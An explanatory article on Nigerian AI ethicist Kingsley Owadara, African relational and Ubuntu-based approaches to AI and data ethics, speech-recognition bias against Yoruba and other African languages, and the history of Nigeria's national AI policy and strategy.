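# Kingsley Owadara on African perspectives in AI ethics

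## Who is Kingsley Owadara, and what has he said about AI?

Kingsley Owadara is a Nigerian AI ethicist at the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics, a non-profit organisation. AI ethics is the study of how people should design, use and govern AI systems, and who is responsible for the harm they cause. Owadara gives talks on the subject, mentors newcomers to the field, and in 2023 helped lead a group of volunteers working on Nigeria's national AI policy.

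Much of the African work on AI ethics starts from the complaint that existing approaches don't fit the continent. In CIPIT's *Ethical AI Development in Africa*, researchers at Strathmore University in Kenya name fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and respect for human rights as guiding principles for AI in Africa. The same five could appear in EU or US guidelines, but the researchers add that Africa lacks guidelines and policies suited to its own conditions, and that African perspectives should carry weight in the worldwide debate. Owadara works in this field, but how far he shares any particular argument made in it is mostly an open question.

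The public record of his views is thin. It consists of two speaker profiles, the slides from one webinar and a university's account of it, a remark in a news article, and the description of a podcast episode. Speakers usually supply the text of such profiles, or at least the facts in them, and Sessionize, the speaker directory that hosts one of the two, warns that it does not vouch for what speakers provide. Both profiles are undated and admiring. They are decent evidence of what Owadara wants to be known for, but weaker evidence of how much he did on any given project.

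### Career and the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics

Owadara has a background in law and computer engineering, according to Sessionize's *Kingsley Owadara*, and has worked in universities, industry and non-governmental organisations. He also writes software in his free time. The profile does not list his degrees or former employers. His background in both fields suits work on AI ethics, since a dispute over a harmful AI system tends to involve the legal question of who has to pay and the engineering question of whether anyone could have prevented the fault.

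The profile gives his current role as Tech Policy and Research Fellow at Emerging Technologies for Emerging Markets (E4E). He has been a mentor for the Artificial Intelligence Community in Ghana and the Teens in AI Global Hackathon, and a researcher with a group called Mankind in Artificial Intelligence. He is a member of the Coalition for Independent Research and of Black in AI, a network that supports Black researchers in the field. None of these entries has a date, so it is hard to tell the order of his roles, and the fellowship may well have ended.

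Sources differ on his position at the Center. He is called the founder in only one source, an article from the Nigerian technology news outlet TechCabal. Thomas Adewumi University (2025), which hosted his webinar, calls him the president, and both speaker profiles list him as an "AI Ethicist" there. These titles are compatible, since the founder of a small non-profit often runs it and does its substantive work too.

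Owadara gives the fullest description of the Center in *AI & Academia*, his slides for that webinar. He describes a non-profit that works for the ethical development, application and governance of AI, under the principles of justice, fairness, transparency and accountability. Its mission is a "balanced and inclusive environment" in which AI adds to human capabilities, protects human rights, and contributes to social well-being and sustainable global development. This statement mentions Africa only in the organisation's name. A shorter statement, printed by the AI auditing company BABL AI in 2024, says the Center's task is to explore, understand and address the ethical implications of AI "across Africa". Almost nobody in the field opposes fairness or transparency, so a mission in those terms does not explain what an African centre would do differently from one in London or Toronto.

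Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Chief Operating Officer Leads Session on AI Bias and Risk*, reported that the Center had hosted an AI Ethics Summer School, where BABL AI's co-founder Jeffery Recker taught an introductory session on bias and ways to reduce the risks of AI. The notice is dated 27 August 2024, so the Center was active by then, but it is unclear when it began. According to *Kingsley Owadara*, a conference profile from PrivCon Nigeria, Owadara leads the Center's work on writing and refining ethical frameworks. The profile does not name any of these frameworks, so it is difficult to judge what they would require of a developer.

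### The common good and human-centred AI

His most general position, according to Sessionize, is that people should develop and deploy AI for the common good by considering the factors that make it ethical and socially responsible. This is nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that AI is good when its makers attend to what makes it good. To settle a real dispute, the position would need to specify whose good counts when interests conflict. For example, face recognition cameras might make a market safer but also let the police follow every trader who works there. Supporters and opponents of the cameras could both appeal to the common good.

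According to PrivCon Nigeria, Owadara promotes human-centred AI in the African context. This means putting human interests and values first throughout an AI system's life, from training to deployment.

The emphasis on the whole life of a system implies more than testing a finished product for unfair results and fixing what the tests find. During design, developers have to ask what problem the system is for and who asked for a solution. During training, they have to ask whose data they are using and whether those people agreed. At deployment, someone has to check whether the place resembles the one the developers had in mind, and once the system is in use, whether people it harms have anywhere to complain. For example, an app that learned to recognise crop disease from photographs of European farms might do very well in the laboratory and fail in a cassava field. A test at the end of development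 would miss the fault unless the testers had thought of cassava. These lifecycle questions are standard in AI ethics, and it is not clear which of them Owadara would emphasise most.

His profile on Sessionize also credits him with a deep understanding of AI's potential effects on individuals, communities and the environment, particularly in Africa. This is a claim about expertise more than a position, but it is informative that the list goes beyond individuals, whom privacy law mostly protects. A community can suffer even when no one's personal data leaks, for instance if a lender's software marks down everyone from a certain district, and environmental damage can reach people who have never used the system that caused it. Neither profile mentions Ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person is a person through other persons. The attention to communities fits Ubuntu and the broader relational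 ethics that many African philosophers defend, which starts from relationships and community, but many people who have never heard of Ubuntu also worry about communities.

### Talks and a podcast

The subjects of three of his conference talks are on record, but his arguments are not. He spoke on "AI for Smart City: Ethical Consideration" at an AI Summit in Kenya, though Sessionize does not give the year. A smart city uses sensors, cameras and software to run services such as traffic control and street lighting. The obvious ethical difficulty is consent, because residents cannot stop using the streets as easily as they can delete an app they dislike.

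He also spoke about AI and workplace safety at the 23rd World Congress on Safety and Health at Work, held in Sydney in November 2023. AI can help protect workers, for example by warning them that a machine is overheating, but employers can use much the same sensors to time workers' breaks. PrivCon Nigeria reports that he addressed "critical issues" in this area but does not specify them.

Owadara gave his talk in Germany at the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab, part of the University of Bonn's Institute for Science and Ethics. PrivCon Nigeria describes the talk as a case for using AI in sustainable development projects in Africa, and gives no date. It may have been part of the lab's conference from 30 May to 1 June 2023, but this is a guess. The lab's *Bonn Sustainable AI Conference 2023* counts 94 speakers from 27 countries and names only some of them, not including Owadara.

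Whatever the occasion, Owadara was bringing an optimistic subject to a fairly sceptical host. The lab chose a cross-cultural theme for 2023 partly because certain countries do much of the early production work for AI and deal with its waste, but may never see the benefits. Keynote speakers that year warned against treating AI as a magic wand and said it could deepen colonial and post-colonial dependence. Anyone who recommends AI for African development has to address that concern, because a project can reach its development target and still leave the country more dependent than before if the data, computing power and profits are all abroad. An advocate could reply that going without AI does harm too, and that countries should respond to the risk of dependence by seeking better terms rather than abstaining. It is not known whether Owadara made this reply or a different one.

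The description of Owadara's appearance on the podcast Africa Tech Radio also lists his subjects without giving his arguments. The episode, "Conscience Computing: How is AI Being Used Unethically?", covers topics from data privacy and bias to responsibility and liability. Bias here means systematic error that falls harder on some groups than on others. Lawyers distinguish responsibility, which is about who ought to answer for a harm, from liability, which is about whom the law compels to pay for it. If a hospital relies on a faulty diagnostic program and a patient dies, most people would hold the hospital at least partly responsible, but the law might make the doctor or the manufacturer liable, or nobody. Someone with Owadara's training would naturally take up both questions. The episode is also the clearest sign that he has publicly discussed data, which matters a good deal to other African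 writers on AI, but the description does not include his view of who should control it.

### Advice on research and on elections

His views are clearer on two practical matters. One is the use of AI in academic research, the subject of the webinar that Thomas Adewumi University, in Nigeria's Kwara State, reported on 28 February 2025. Owadara asked on one slide whether researchers should use AI at all, and answered on the next that it depends on the institution's policy on AI in research.

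According to Thomas Adewumi University, Owadara said that researchers should verify whatever an AI system gives them, do the critical analysis themselves, and treat the technology as a tool, never as a replacement for independent thought. "Outsmart the AI tool so your work remains original," he told them.

The rest of the slides help to explain why he drew the line at critical analysis. Owadara opened with the reasons people do research. He listed the researcher's own development first, including curiosity, personal growth, better problem-solving and what he called "critical resilience", and put advancing knowledge after that. A researcher who hands the analysis to a program misses that development, even if the analysis is right and adds just as much to knowledge. Owadara may or may not have explained this connection to his audience, but it is a better defence of his rule than the unreliability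 of AI, an argument that weakens as the systems improve.

He then made a table dividing a research project into eight phases, from the first idea to publication, and included a reminder about references or attribution in seven of them. The table does not mention AI. He is probably worried about plagiarism, since a researcher who pastes in generated text may be passing off other people's work without knowing whose it is.

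Leaving institutions to decide whether researchers may use AI is difficult because some have no policy, and a permissive one might allow the reliance on AI that Owadara warned against. The sensible reading is that the policy settles whether a researcher may use AI, but the duties to check its output and to think for oneself hold under any policy. In practice, it is hard to tell when AI stops being a tool and becomes a substitute for the researcher's own thinking. Summarising forty papers involves selecting what matters in them, so a researcher who works from a program's summaries has unintentionally handed over some of the critical analysis. The university's account does not cover such cases.

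Owadara has also commented on AI in elections. In May 2025 Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, set up an Artificial Intelligence Division to improve its decision-making, engage voters and fight disinformation. Owadara told TechCabal that the commission must do more than set up new divisions and must invest in training, including for electoral officials. Outside his work on the national policy, this is his most specific demand on record of a public body.

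He has a point, because a specialist unit at headquarters can analyse a forged recording, but officials elsewhere in the commission may have to respond before the analysis arrives, to voters who have already heard it. Quadri, another of TechCabal's interviewees, said this is a particular danger in Nigeria because people trust pictures and voice recordings a lot, and although many voters can recognise a crudely altered photograph, deepfakes and AI-generated audio are much harder to detect. Her observation also suggests that trained officials may be little better than anyone else at hearing that a voice is synthetic. Training would probably do more good if it covered procedure, such as how to trace where a recording came from, whom to alert, and how to issue a correction that voters will believe.

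## What would African values change in AI ethics and data practice?

Owadara wants AI that puts people first and serves the common good, and he has discussed data privacy and bias on Africa Tech Radio. However, other scholars have set out the arguments about what African values would change.

### Ubuntu and relational ethics

Many of these scholars start from Ubuntu, the idea that people become persons through one another. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, associate it with generosity, hospitality, compassion and friendliness. They would keep the principles that most AI guidelines share, such as fairness and privacy, and use Ubuntu to guide how people apply them. Some principles would need adjusting, such as respect for autonomy. Western ethicists usually take it to mean letting a person decide alone, which may fit badly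 where communities make decisions together.

Ubuntu is a form of relational ethics, unlike individualist ethics, which starts from the separate person. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), Samuel Segun distinguishes two versions of Ubuntu. In the first, which Segun attributes to Ifeanyi Menkiti and Augustine Shutte among others, people become fully human through relationships, and an act is right if it helps them do so. Segun prefers the second, from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, which treats certain relationships as good in themselves. In these relationships, people identify with one another, thinking "we" more than "I", and show solidarity by acting for one another's good.

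Segun has in mind versions of Kant's ethics that base human dignity on reason and free choice. Metz bases dignity on the capacity to take part in relationships, even if only as someone others care for, so a newborn who cannot reason still has it. Segun notes that Metz's view might also bring care robots and robot nannies into the moral community, if people come to feel solidarity with them. Many readers will count that implication against the theory.

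Segun calls this relational ethic African in the way that American football is American, although people play it elsewhere. He does not claim that only Africans value relationships.

### Segun's argument about corporate AI

Segun argues that the corporate drive to put AI into every part of life endangers two values: communitarianism, which rests on relationships, and human dignity, which rests on a view of what makes someone a person. Companies adopt AI to cut costs, raise revenue or work more efficiently, and they measure the return in money, so ethics tends to be an afterthought. A company with those aims treats workers and users as means to profit, whereas under African relational ethics, people should treat one another as ends and seek shared prosperity.

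Owadara's evidence on communitarianism begins with cheap labour for labelling training data and with companies that take data from Africa without informed consent. He also finds two kinds of fault in AI systems. "Negative added values" are harmful tendencies that a system brings with it, as when a social media feed keeps someone scrolling alone or a recruiting program rejects good applicants who lack an Ivy League degree. "Absent values" are local concerns that developers left out because they were designing for another place. For example, during protests against the police in October 2020, Nigerians posted pictures of police abuses on Facebook. The company's software, developed to fight disinformation after the 2016 US election, flagged the pictures as false and deleted them.

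On dignity, Segun objects that face recognition reduces a person to measurements, and that a false match can put someone in jail, away from family and friends. He also objects that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, relies on historical data, which leaves little room for forgiveness or reconciliation.

The examples support the modest conclusion that these values are at risk, but they give less support to the claim that the profit motive is to blame. Police forces don't use face recognition to make money, and Facebook's mistake in Nigeria came from ignorance of the country, so a charity could have made it too. A selfish motive can also have good effects, since a phone company that cares only about revenue still lets relatives talk across a continent. Segun would need evidence that profitable AI generally weakens relationships, and he offers little. He cites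 a finding that depression is three times as common among young adults on social media, but this is a correlation, and unhappy people may spend more time online.

Another problem is that most of these examples are wrong by almost any ethical standard. A Kantian would also condemn jailing people on false matches, and the complaint that companies use people as mere means comes from Kant. African values would change AI ethics most where they conflict with individualist ones, and COMPAS is probably the best example. An individualist might accept a forecast of reoffending if it is accurate, but someone who thinks offenders can repair relationships by making amends has a reason to object even then. Segun leaves it to future research to work out how developers could build such values into a system.

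### How missing data leads to unequal error

Representation bias is error or unfairness that arises because some groups are missing or scarce in a system's data. Gwagwa and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The "uncounted" appear in no database, the "unaccounted" appear only partly because they have less access to digital services, and the "discounted" appear in databases but have too little money to interest governments or companies.

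Underrepresentation in training data leads almost automatically to unequal error rates, because training adjusts a system to reduce its average error across all examples. If one example in ten thousand is in Yoruba, mistakes in Yoruba barely affect the average, so training does little to correct them. Test data often has the same gaps, so developers see a good score and release the system.

Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested 11 speech systems on the same 2,000 recordings of speech that mixes English and Yoruba in one sentence. They gave the systems no extra training and checked the transcripts word by word. Three systems added so much text that nobody had spoken that they were useless for transcription. The other eight got 33% to 46% of the English words wrong, and at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words. When a speaker switched from English into Yoruba, these systems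 missed the first Yoruba word at least 95% of the time. Word error rate, the usual summary score, counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. It hid most of this, and a system's rank on it had almost no relation to its rank on Yoruba.

These numbers do not show that AI cannot transcribe Yoruba, because the test used one collection of short recordings and included some systems built mainly for English. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems with broad African coverage on spontaneous speech and found word error rates of 27% to 44% for Yoruba. Sahara-v2, the best system on average, was trained on regional data, but it comes from Intron Health, where all three researchers work.

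Word error rate is also a harsh measure for a tonal language, because one wrong tone makes the whole word wrong. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a Yoruba result with a word error rate of 79% but an error rate of only 15% on the phonetic features that make up the sounds. But tone probably does not explain the collapse that Okocha and Grant found. When they ignored tone marks and the dots under letters, the word error rate of six of the eight usable systems changed by less than one percentage point.

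The best evidence that missing data causes such gaps is that adding data narrows them. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognition models on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, not including Yoruba. The best existing model that covered all 19 had an average word error rate of 52.3%. A related model less than a quarter of its size reached 31.5% after training on local recordings. The error rate fell by 48.5 points for Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, but did not improve for Lingala, which existing models already handled fairly well. Some of the improvement came from matching the style of the recordings, since the retrained model did worse than before on speech read aloud.

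In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) compared 52 models on 39 African languages and concluded that script and spelling can matter more than the amount of training data. Arabic had the highest character error rate, above 90%, despite having more data than most of the other languages. That figure is a median over all the models, including 19 trained only on English, so it is a poor guide to how the best models perform on Arabic. Eleven models from two families with wide language coverage had median character error rates of 9% to 20% across the languages, while the next best model had 46%.

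Better coverage clearly helps, but the case for it doesn't depend on Ubuntu. An individualist who believes in equal treatment also wants a system that works for Yoruba speakers. African values have more to add on how people should collect the missing data and who should control it afterwards.

### A framework from African scholarship

*African Data Ethics* (2025) looks for answers in a thematic analysis of African scholarship from several disciplines. This method involves labelling passages by topic and grouping the labels into broader themes. One version of the paper identifies seven major principles from 47 documents, and another identifies six from 50.

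The seven-principle version calls for:

- decolonising, and challenging unequal power within African societies
- putting all communities at the centre
- upholding universal good
- practising communalism
- data self-determination
- investing in data institutions and infrastructure
- giving priority to education and young people

Data self-determination is the power of a community or country to decide how others collect, use and share data about it. It is perhaps the largest departure from ordinary privacy rules, which mostly give rights to individuals. To exercise this power, a country would also need the investment on the list, because it would have little control if all its data sat on foreign servers.

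The researchers compared their framework with others that represent particular groups or regions, six in one version and seven in the other. They found similar coverage but different interpretations of shared values. This is weak evidence that the principles are uniquely African. It better supports the claim that people who agree on the wording of principles may disagree about what to do.

A study of this kind can show which ideas recur in the scholarship and how they fit together, but not how many Africans hold them, because scholars who write about data ethics are a small and unusual group. A different selection of documents might also give a different list. Showing that projects turn out better when they follow the principles would require comparing actual projects. The comparison with other frameworks may also be biased, because researchers who measure other frameworks against their own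 categories are likely to find their own framework the most complete.

### An example: recording a Nigerian language

The following illustration does not come from Owadara. A company wants to sell speech recognition in Tiv, a language of central Nigeria, and pays 250 speakers to read sentences aloud.

*NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation project for Nigerian languages, shows what good practice with individual speakers can look like. Its researchers recorded more than 250 people with their informed consent and paid each $15 for about 250 sentences, which they call a fair rate in Nigeria. They avoided private or sensitive sentences, plan to withhold names and contact details, and will prohibit attempts to identify speakers from the data.

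If the Tiv company did the same, it would have treated its 250 speakers decently. But the finished system will work on everyone who speaks Tiv, and those 250 cannot consent for the rest. Nor can a speaker protect anyone by refusing, because the company can use a neighbour's recordings instead. A bank might use the system to serve other Tiv speakers by phone, or a security agency might use it to listen to them.

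| | Individual consent | What self-determination and communal benefit would add |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | Each speaker | A body that Tiv speakers accept as theirs |
| What they agree to | Use of that speaker's recordings | The whole collection, and systems that learn from it |
| A new use or a sale | Allowed if the form covers it | The body has to agree again |
| What they get | A payment to each speaker | Something for other Tiv speakers too, such as free use in clinics or a share of revenue |

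Some projects already go beyond individual consent. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a dataset of Kenyan languages, requires users to fill in a request form so that they can be tracked, and prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. However, its open licence, CC BY 4.0, lets people copy and sell the recordings if they credit the source. It is hard to see how the prohibition would bind someone who got a copy from a third party.

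The hardest part for the company would be finding the right body to give consent. Tiv speakers live in several Nigerian states and abroad, and a council of elders might consist mostly of men. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) cites a feminist critique by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who warn that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can perpetuate the exclusion of women. A sensible safeguard is to require consent from both the body and each speaker, so that the body can refuse the project but cannot offer anyone's voice without that person's agreement.

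### Does Ubuntu change any decisions?

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu can be as useful as its advocates expect. Descriptions of it rely on words such as solidarity and harmony, which are vague and not specifically African. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was also imprecise in a 2021 resolution, which listed Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although the first is an example of the second. Yilma points out that developers cannot work out what to build from the idea that a person is a person through others.

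Afrika Techno Policy, a blog on AI, law and political economy, finds a similar weakness in much of the literature. Authors describe a harm such as bias or data extraction and present Ubuntu as the alternative, but don't show how it would change a decision. Segun's paper partly fits this description, since it ends without practical guidance.

Yilma also denies that Ubuntu can represent the continent. Its own advocates place it mainly in southern Africa, and even there its influence is uncertain. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned it, but the current one does not. Metz's account of African ethics leaves out the Arab north, and Segun limits his claims to sub-Saharan traditions that scholars have discussed in English. Yilma adds that migrants in South Africa have suffered xenophobic attacks, but this is a weaker point, because people everywhere fail to live up to their ideals. Africa's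 diversity is a more serious problem, because sharing a continent gives a Tiv speaker in Nigeria no special reason to accept a southern African ethic.

Afrika Techno Policy argues that relational ideas change decisions about consent and privacy, though it criticizes the wider literature. Data about one person affects others, so individual permission cannot justify every use, and responsible use requires collective oversight. Some authors propose a data commons, which a community governs as a shared resource.

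Suppose the security agency offers to buy the Tiv system to transcribe intercepted calls, and the consent forms allowed "sale of speech technology". If individual consent is enough, the company may sell. On the relational view it may not, because the people the agency will overhear have the most at stake, and neither they nor anyone speaking for them has agreed. An individualist could also oppose the sale by arguing that surveillance violates callers' rights. But that objection depends on how the agency uses the system, whereas the relational view gives Tiv speakers a say before any sale, even to a harmless buyer.

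So relational ethics can change a decision, contrary to the charge that it never does, but this is a weaker defence of Ubuntu itself. Afrika Techno Policy says that feminist ethics supports the same view of data, and the company could follow every rule in the table without having heard of Ubuntu. Data self-determination is also better suited to Africa's diversity, since it lets each community decide according to its members' own values. Yilma, who wants a plural African AI ethics, could accept that.

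Negotiating an agreement could still be slow and expensive. If it takes two years, the company may choose another language, and Tiv speakers will be left with systems that barely work in their language. A standard contract that many language communities could adapt would make negotiation faster and less expensive, and make it harder for a company to play one community off against another.

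## What part did Owadara play in Nigeria's AI policy, and what came of it?

Owadara led one of the volunteer teams that drafted a national AI policy for Nigeria in 2022 and 2023. The government does not seem to have adopted their draft. It later published a national AI strategy, which came from a separate process. In late 2026, Nigeria still appeared to have no law specifically on AI.

A policy states a government's position on a subject and the principles it means to follow. A strategy sets goals, with steps and a timetable for reaching them. Neither binds private companies by itself, but a law does because courts and regulators can enforce it. A bill must pass both houses of Nigeria's National Assembly and receive the president's assent to become law.

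### The Volunteer Expert Group

The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the government's technology policy, convened the Volunteer Expert Group. The best account of the group is a speech NITDA's director general gave at its last meeting, published as Abdullahi (2023), *AI requires policies to guide its development and deployment in Nigeria*. NITDA called for volunteers on 11 August 2022, received 351 applications from Nigeria and abroad, and chose 63 people. They first met on 19 October and split into seven clusters by subject. By the final meeting on 7 March 2023, they had held more than eight virtual meetings and several smaller ones.

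They produced a draft policy in less than five months, with an average of nine volunteers per cluster. The draft covered education and research, finance, health, media and telecommunications, labour and productivity, security, and "General and Special Issues". NITDA staff then took over to prepare the document for publication.

Imah (2023), in *AI Deployment*, gives the same numbers and dates but mostly repeats the speech, so the article is not independent confirmation. TechEconomy's *National Policy on Artificial Intelligence ready for transmission to FEC* adds that a team from NITDA wrote the draft with the volunteers. It is not known who wrote which parts or how much NITDA changed afterwards, so it is hard to credit any passage to a cluster, let alone to one member.

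### Which cluster did Owadara lead?

Owadara's Sessionize profile lists him as team lead of the General Cluster, while his PrivCon Nigeria profile gives him a "pivotal leadership role" in the Ethics Cluster in 2023. No official list of the group's members or team leads seems to be public.

The two names probably refer to the same cluster. None of the seven areas in Abdullahi's speech is called ethics, but "General and Special Issues" included building safe and responsible AI and making Nigerian culture and values "digitally visible". Its leader could fairly call it the general cluster or, to an audience interested in ethics, the ethics cluster. This inference assumes that the draft's seven areas match the seven clusters.

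The date is also slightly odd, because the group did most of its work in 2022. Owadara may have taken over the cluster partway through, or the profile may give the year the work ended. Both profiles describe a leading role in one cluster, which is much less than leading the whole policy, and no clause of the draft can be traced to him.

### From the volunteers' draft to a national strategy

After the final meeting, TechEconomy reported that the draft would soon go to the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet. There is no sign that the council approved it. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) covers more than two dozen Nigerian laws, bills, strategies and guidelines that affect AI, but not the volunteers' policy.

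A new government took office in Nigeria in May 2023, and its communications minister, Bosun Tijani, largely restarted work on AI policy. That year the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (FMCIDE), which oversees NITDA, announced that it would recruit leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent from around the world to write a national strategy. It held a four-day workshop in April 2024 and produced a draft that August, FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024).

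The strategy's writers knew about the earlier project. FMCIDE thanked NITDA for its help, and the final version's references include a newspaper article on developing the AI policy, published the day after NITDA's call for volunteers. But the ministry did not name the volunteers' draft among the existing policies behind its strategy, and it traced the idea of a strategy to its own plan of October 2023. The volunteers' ideas may still have reached the strategy through NITDA, but checking this would require comparing the two texts, and the volunteers' draft does not seem to be public.

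The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), a research centre under NITDA, has posted the final version of its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) on its website. The strategy's list of contributors has 151 entries, 22 of them for people from Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Owadara is not on it, and neither is anyone from the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics. The list covers consultation on the strategy, so his absence reveals little about his part in the earlier group, but it does suggest that he had no formal role in the final document.

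Sources disagree about when the strategy came out. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* dates its publication to 2024, presumably meaning the draft. Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches national AI strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025) reports a launch in April 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the ministry published it on 19 September 2025 as a "living document". In March 2026, TechEconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) described final approval by the National Assembly as still pending. A ministry can follow its own strategy without that approval, and approval would not by itself make the strategy law.

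### Ethics, culture and data in the strategy

The August 2024 draft has ten guiding principles. Its ethical principles of transparency, fairness, accountability and respect for human rights are familiar from guidelines elsewhere. On inclusion, FMCIDE wants everyone to have access to AI regardless of background or gender, and marginalised groups to share in the benefits. Under a "human-centric" principle, AI should enhance people's capabilities, autonomy and dignity. Owadara also promotes human-centred AI, but so do many others, so the shared phrase is not evidence that he influenced the text.

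The strongest statement on culture is in the introduction, where the ministry writes that local communities must be able to bring their own perspective and cultural context to AI, so that they can decide what counts as safe use and whether AI is useful to them at all. This is close to data self-determination and may go further, since a community that found AI useless could presumably reject it.

The principle on data is weaker. It calls for privacy, consent, fairness and collecting only the data needed, and it promises "individuals and communities" the knowledge and resources to take part in shaping AI policy. Under it, the company recording Tiv speech would need consent from the people it recorded. Other Tiv speakers could learn about the technology and lobby the government, but no representative body could refuse the project on their behalf.

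The draft also leaves out communities when it discusses trade-offs. FMCIDE describes the conflict over privacy as one between the individual and the state, which needs data to do good or prevent harm. But it sensibly suggests surveying Nigerians' attitudes to privacy before writing policy. A good survey would be better evidence of what Nigerians value than any scholar's account of African ethics.

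Much of the method came from abroad. The ministry recommended a World Economic Forum template for a "minimum viable" national strategy and a framework from Boston Consulting Group, and it took guidance from a Google report on AI in developing countries. The report's first recommendation is that governments put cloud computing first in everything. Elsewhere in the draft, the ministry prefers Nigerian-made hardware and software, to reduce dependence on foreign technology. These two aims conflict if the cloud belongs to a foreign company such as Google.

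On culture, the government reports the most progress in language. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026) lists six home-grown language models and N-ATLAS, which it describes as Africa's first government-backed multilingual large language model. These models fit the volunteers' aim of making Nigerian culture digitally visible, though nothing shows that the volunteers' draft led to them. That aim is also modest, since visibility gives speakers of a language no say in how anyone uses the models.

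### Who would enforce it?

The ministry planned to create an AI Ethics Expert Group, which would give independent advice and oversee the ethical development of AI, and a separate regulator to enforce ethical standards. Developers' projects would go through a standard ethics assessment. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of national AI policies, lists the expert group and an independent governance body in its summary of the strategy.

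Buza and Taha report that, as of July 2026, the government still only aimed to set up the ethics group, but that it had established a National AI Trust of ten AI experts and ministers in February 2025. However, Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*, reported that Tijani was launching a "vision" for the Trust in June 2026. Perhaps the minister was relaunching a body that had been formally established but was barely operating. An advisory body cannot fine a company, and a regulator with real powers would probably need legislation.

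Several bills would create one. Buza and Taha describe three that deal directly with AI:

- The National AI Regulatory Authority Bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in October 2024, combines four proposals, including one for a central body to enforce AI standards.
- The National AI Commission Bill, introduced in the Senate in February 2025, also proposes a standalone regulator.
- The Nigerian AI Bill, introduced in the House in October 2025, would set rules for the ethical development and use of AI.

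The full texts of these bills are not public, so people outside the Assembly can't easily check whether they give communities any rights over data. The first two bills overlap, and passing both could leave Nigeria with two AI regulators.

A broader bill may become law first. In THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's committee on technology and cybersecurity, said in July that the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks. Most of it concerns electronic contracts and digital government services, but it would also sort AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements for deployment. Buza and Taha, writing a month later, mention only its first reading in 2024. There seem to be no later reports that it passed, so Salisu was probably too optimistic.

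### What data protection law already does

Godwin Agaba Ochube argues in *Nigeria: Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), an opinion piece carried by allAfrica, that the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 governs what happens to data but not what AI systems do with it, so automated bias and discrimination largely fall outside the law.

This is partly right but too strong. Buza and Taha explain that the Act gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a lending app turns someone down, that person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. A directive in force since September 2025 also requires organisations that use AI to process personal data to assess the risks of profiling and automated decisions, build in safeguards, test tools in low-risk settings, monitor them after release, and stop using a tool if they cannot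 adequately reduce its risks.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a lender might argue that the rule does not apply once a clerk has glanced at the program's recommendation. The right also gives little help to Yoruba speakers whose words a speech system gets wrong, since a bad transcript is not usually a decision about anyone. Because the right belongs to individuals, it gives a language community no say over what a company builds from its members' recordings.

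Some of the more specific duties are in rules for particular industries. From March 2028, the Central Bank will require financial institutions to use automated systems against money laundering and to have their AI models independently checked every year for accuracy, fairness and bias. A Senate bill from February 2025 would require companies to store Nigerian users' data in Nigeria. That would give the country more control over its data, but it would not help a community in a dispute with a Nigerian company or the government.

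### Do African values reach policy?

Scholars disagree about how much official documents draw on Ubuntu. Some find that national and continental AI initiatives rarely refer to it, while others say Rwanda used it in its national strategy. Both could be right, since Rwanda may be an exception. Buza and Taha count seven African countries, out of nine they monitor, that have adopted an AI strategy or policy. South Africa, where Ubuntu has its strongest claim, is not among the seven. It withdrew its national AI policy after the document was found to cite nonexistent sources.

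Nigeria fits the general pattern. Ubuntu does not appear in the vision, guiding principles or objectives of the August 2024 draft. That is not surprising in a West African country, and the idea could still be present without the word. One principle is called "Inclusivity and Shared Prosperity", and Segun says people should seek shared prosperity under African relational ethics. But the phrase is common in development policy worldwide, and the ministry explains it as equal access and a fair share of the benefits, which an individualist could also accept.

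The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, has similar priorities to Nigeria's. Buza and Taha summarize it as focusing on skills, innovation and regulation, so that AI supports sustainable development and economic growth. Nigeria's three objectives are economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. Nigeria's document is more specific, with 34 implementation strategies and a target of teaching basic AI skills to 70% of the country's young workforce. The Nigerian draft came out a month after the Union's strategy but was the product of a workshop held in April, so the Union's strategy came too late to have much effect on it. The frameworks Buza and Taha single out in the final Nigerian text come from UNESCO, the United States and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in Britain.

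African governments do include sovereignty and language in their AI documents. In April 2026 the African Union's Peace and Security Council affirmed Africa's "sovereign right" to use AI for peace and development, and called for AI systems in African languages. Both demands suit governments, since sovereignty gives states power and announcing language models brings good publicity. Giving communities the right to refuse a project would take some of that power from the state, which may be why this part of the scholarship has had the least success.
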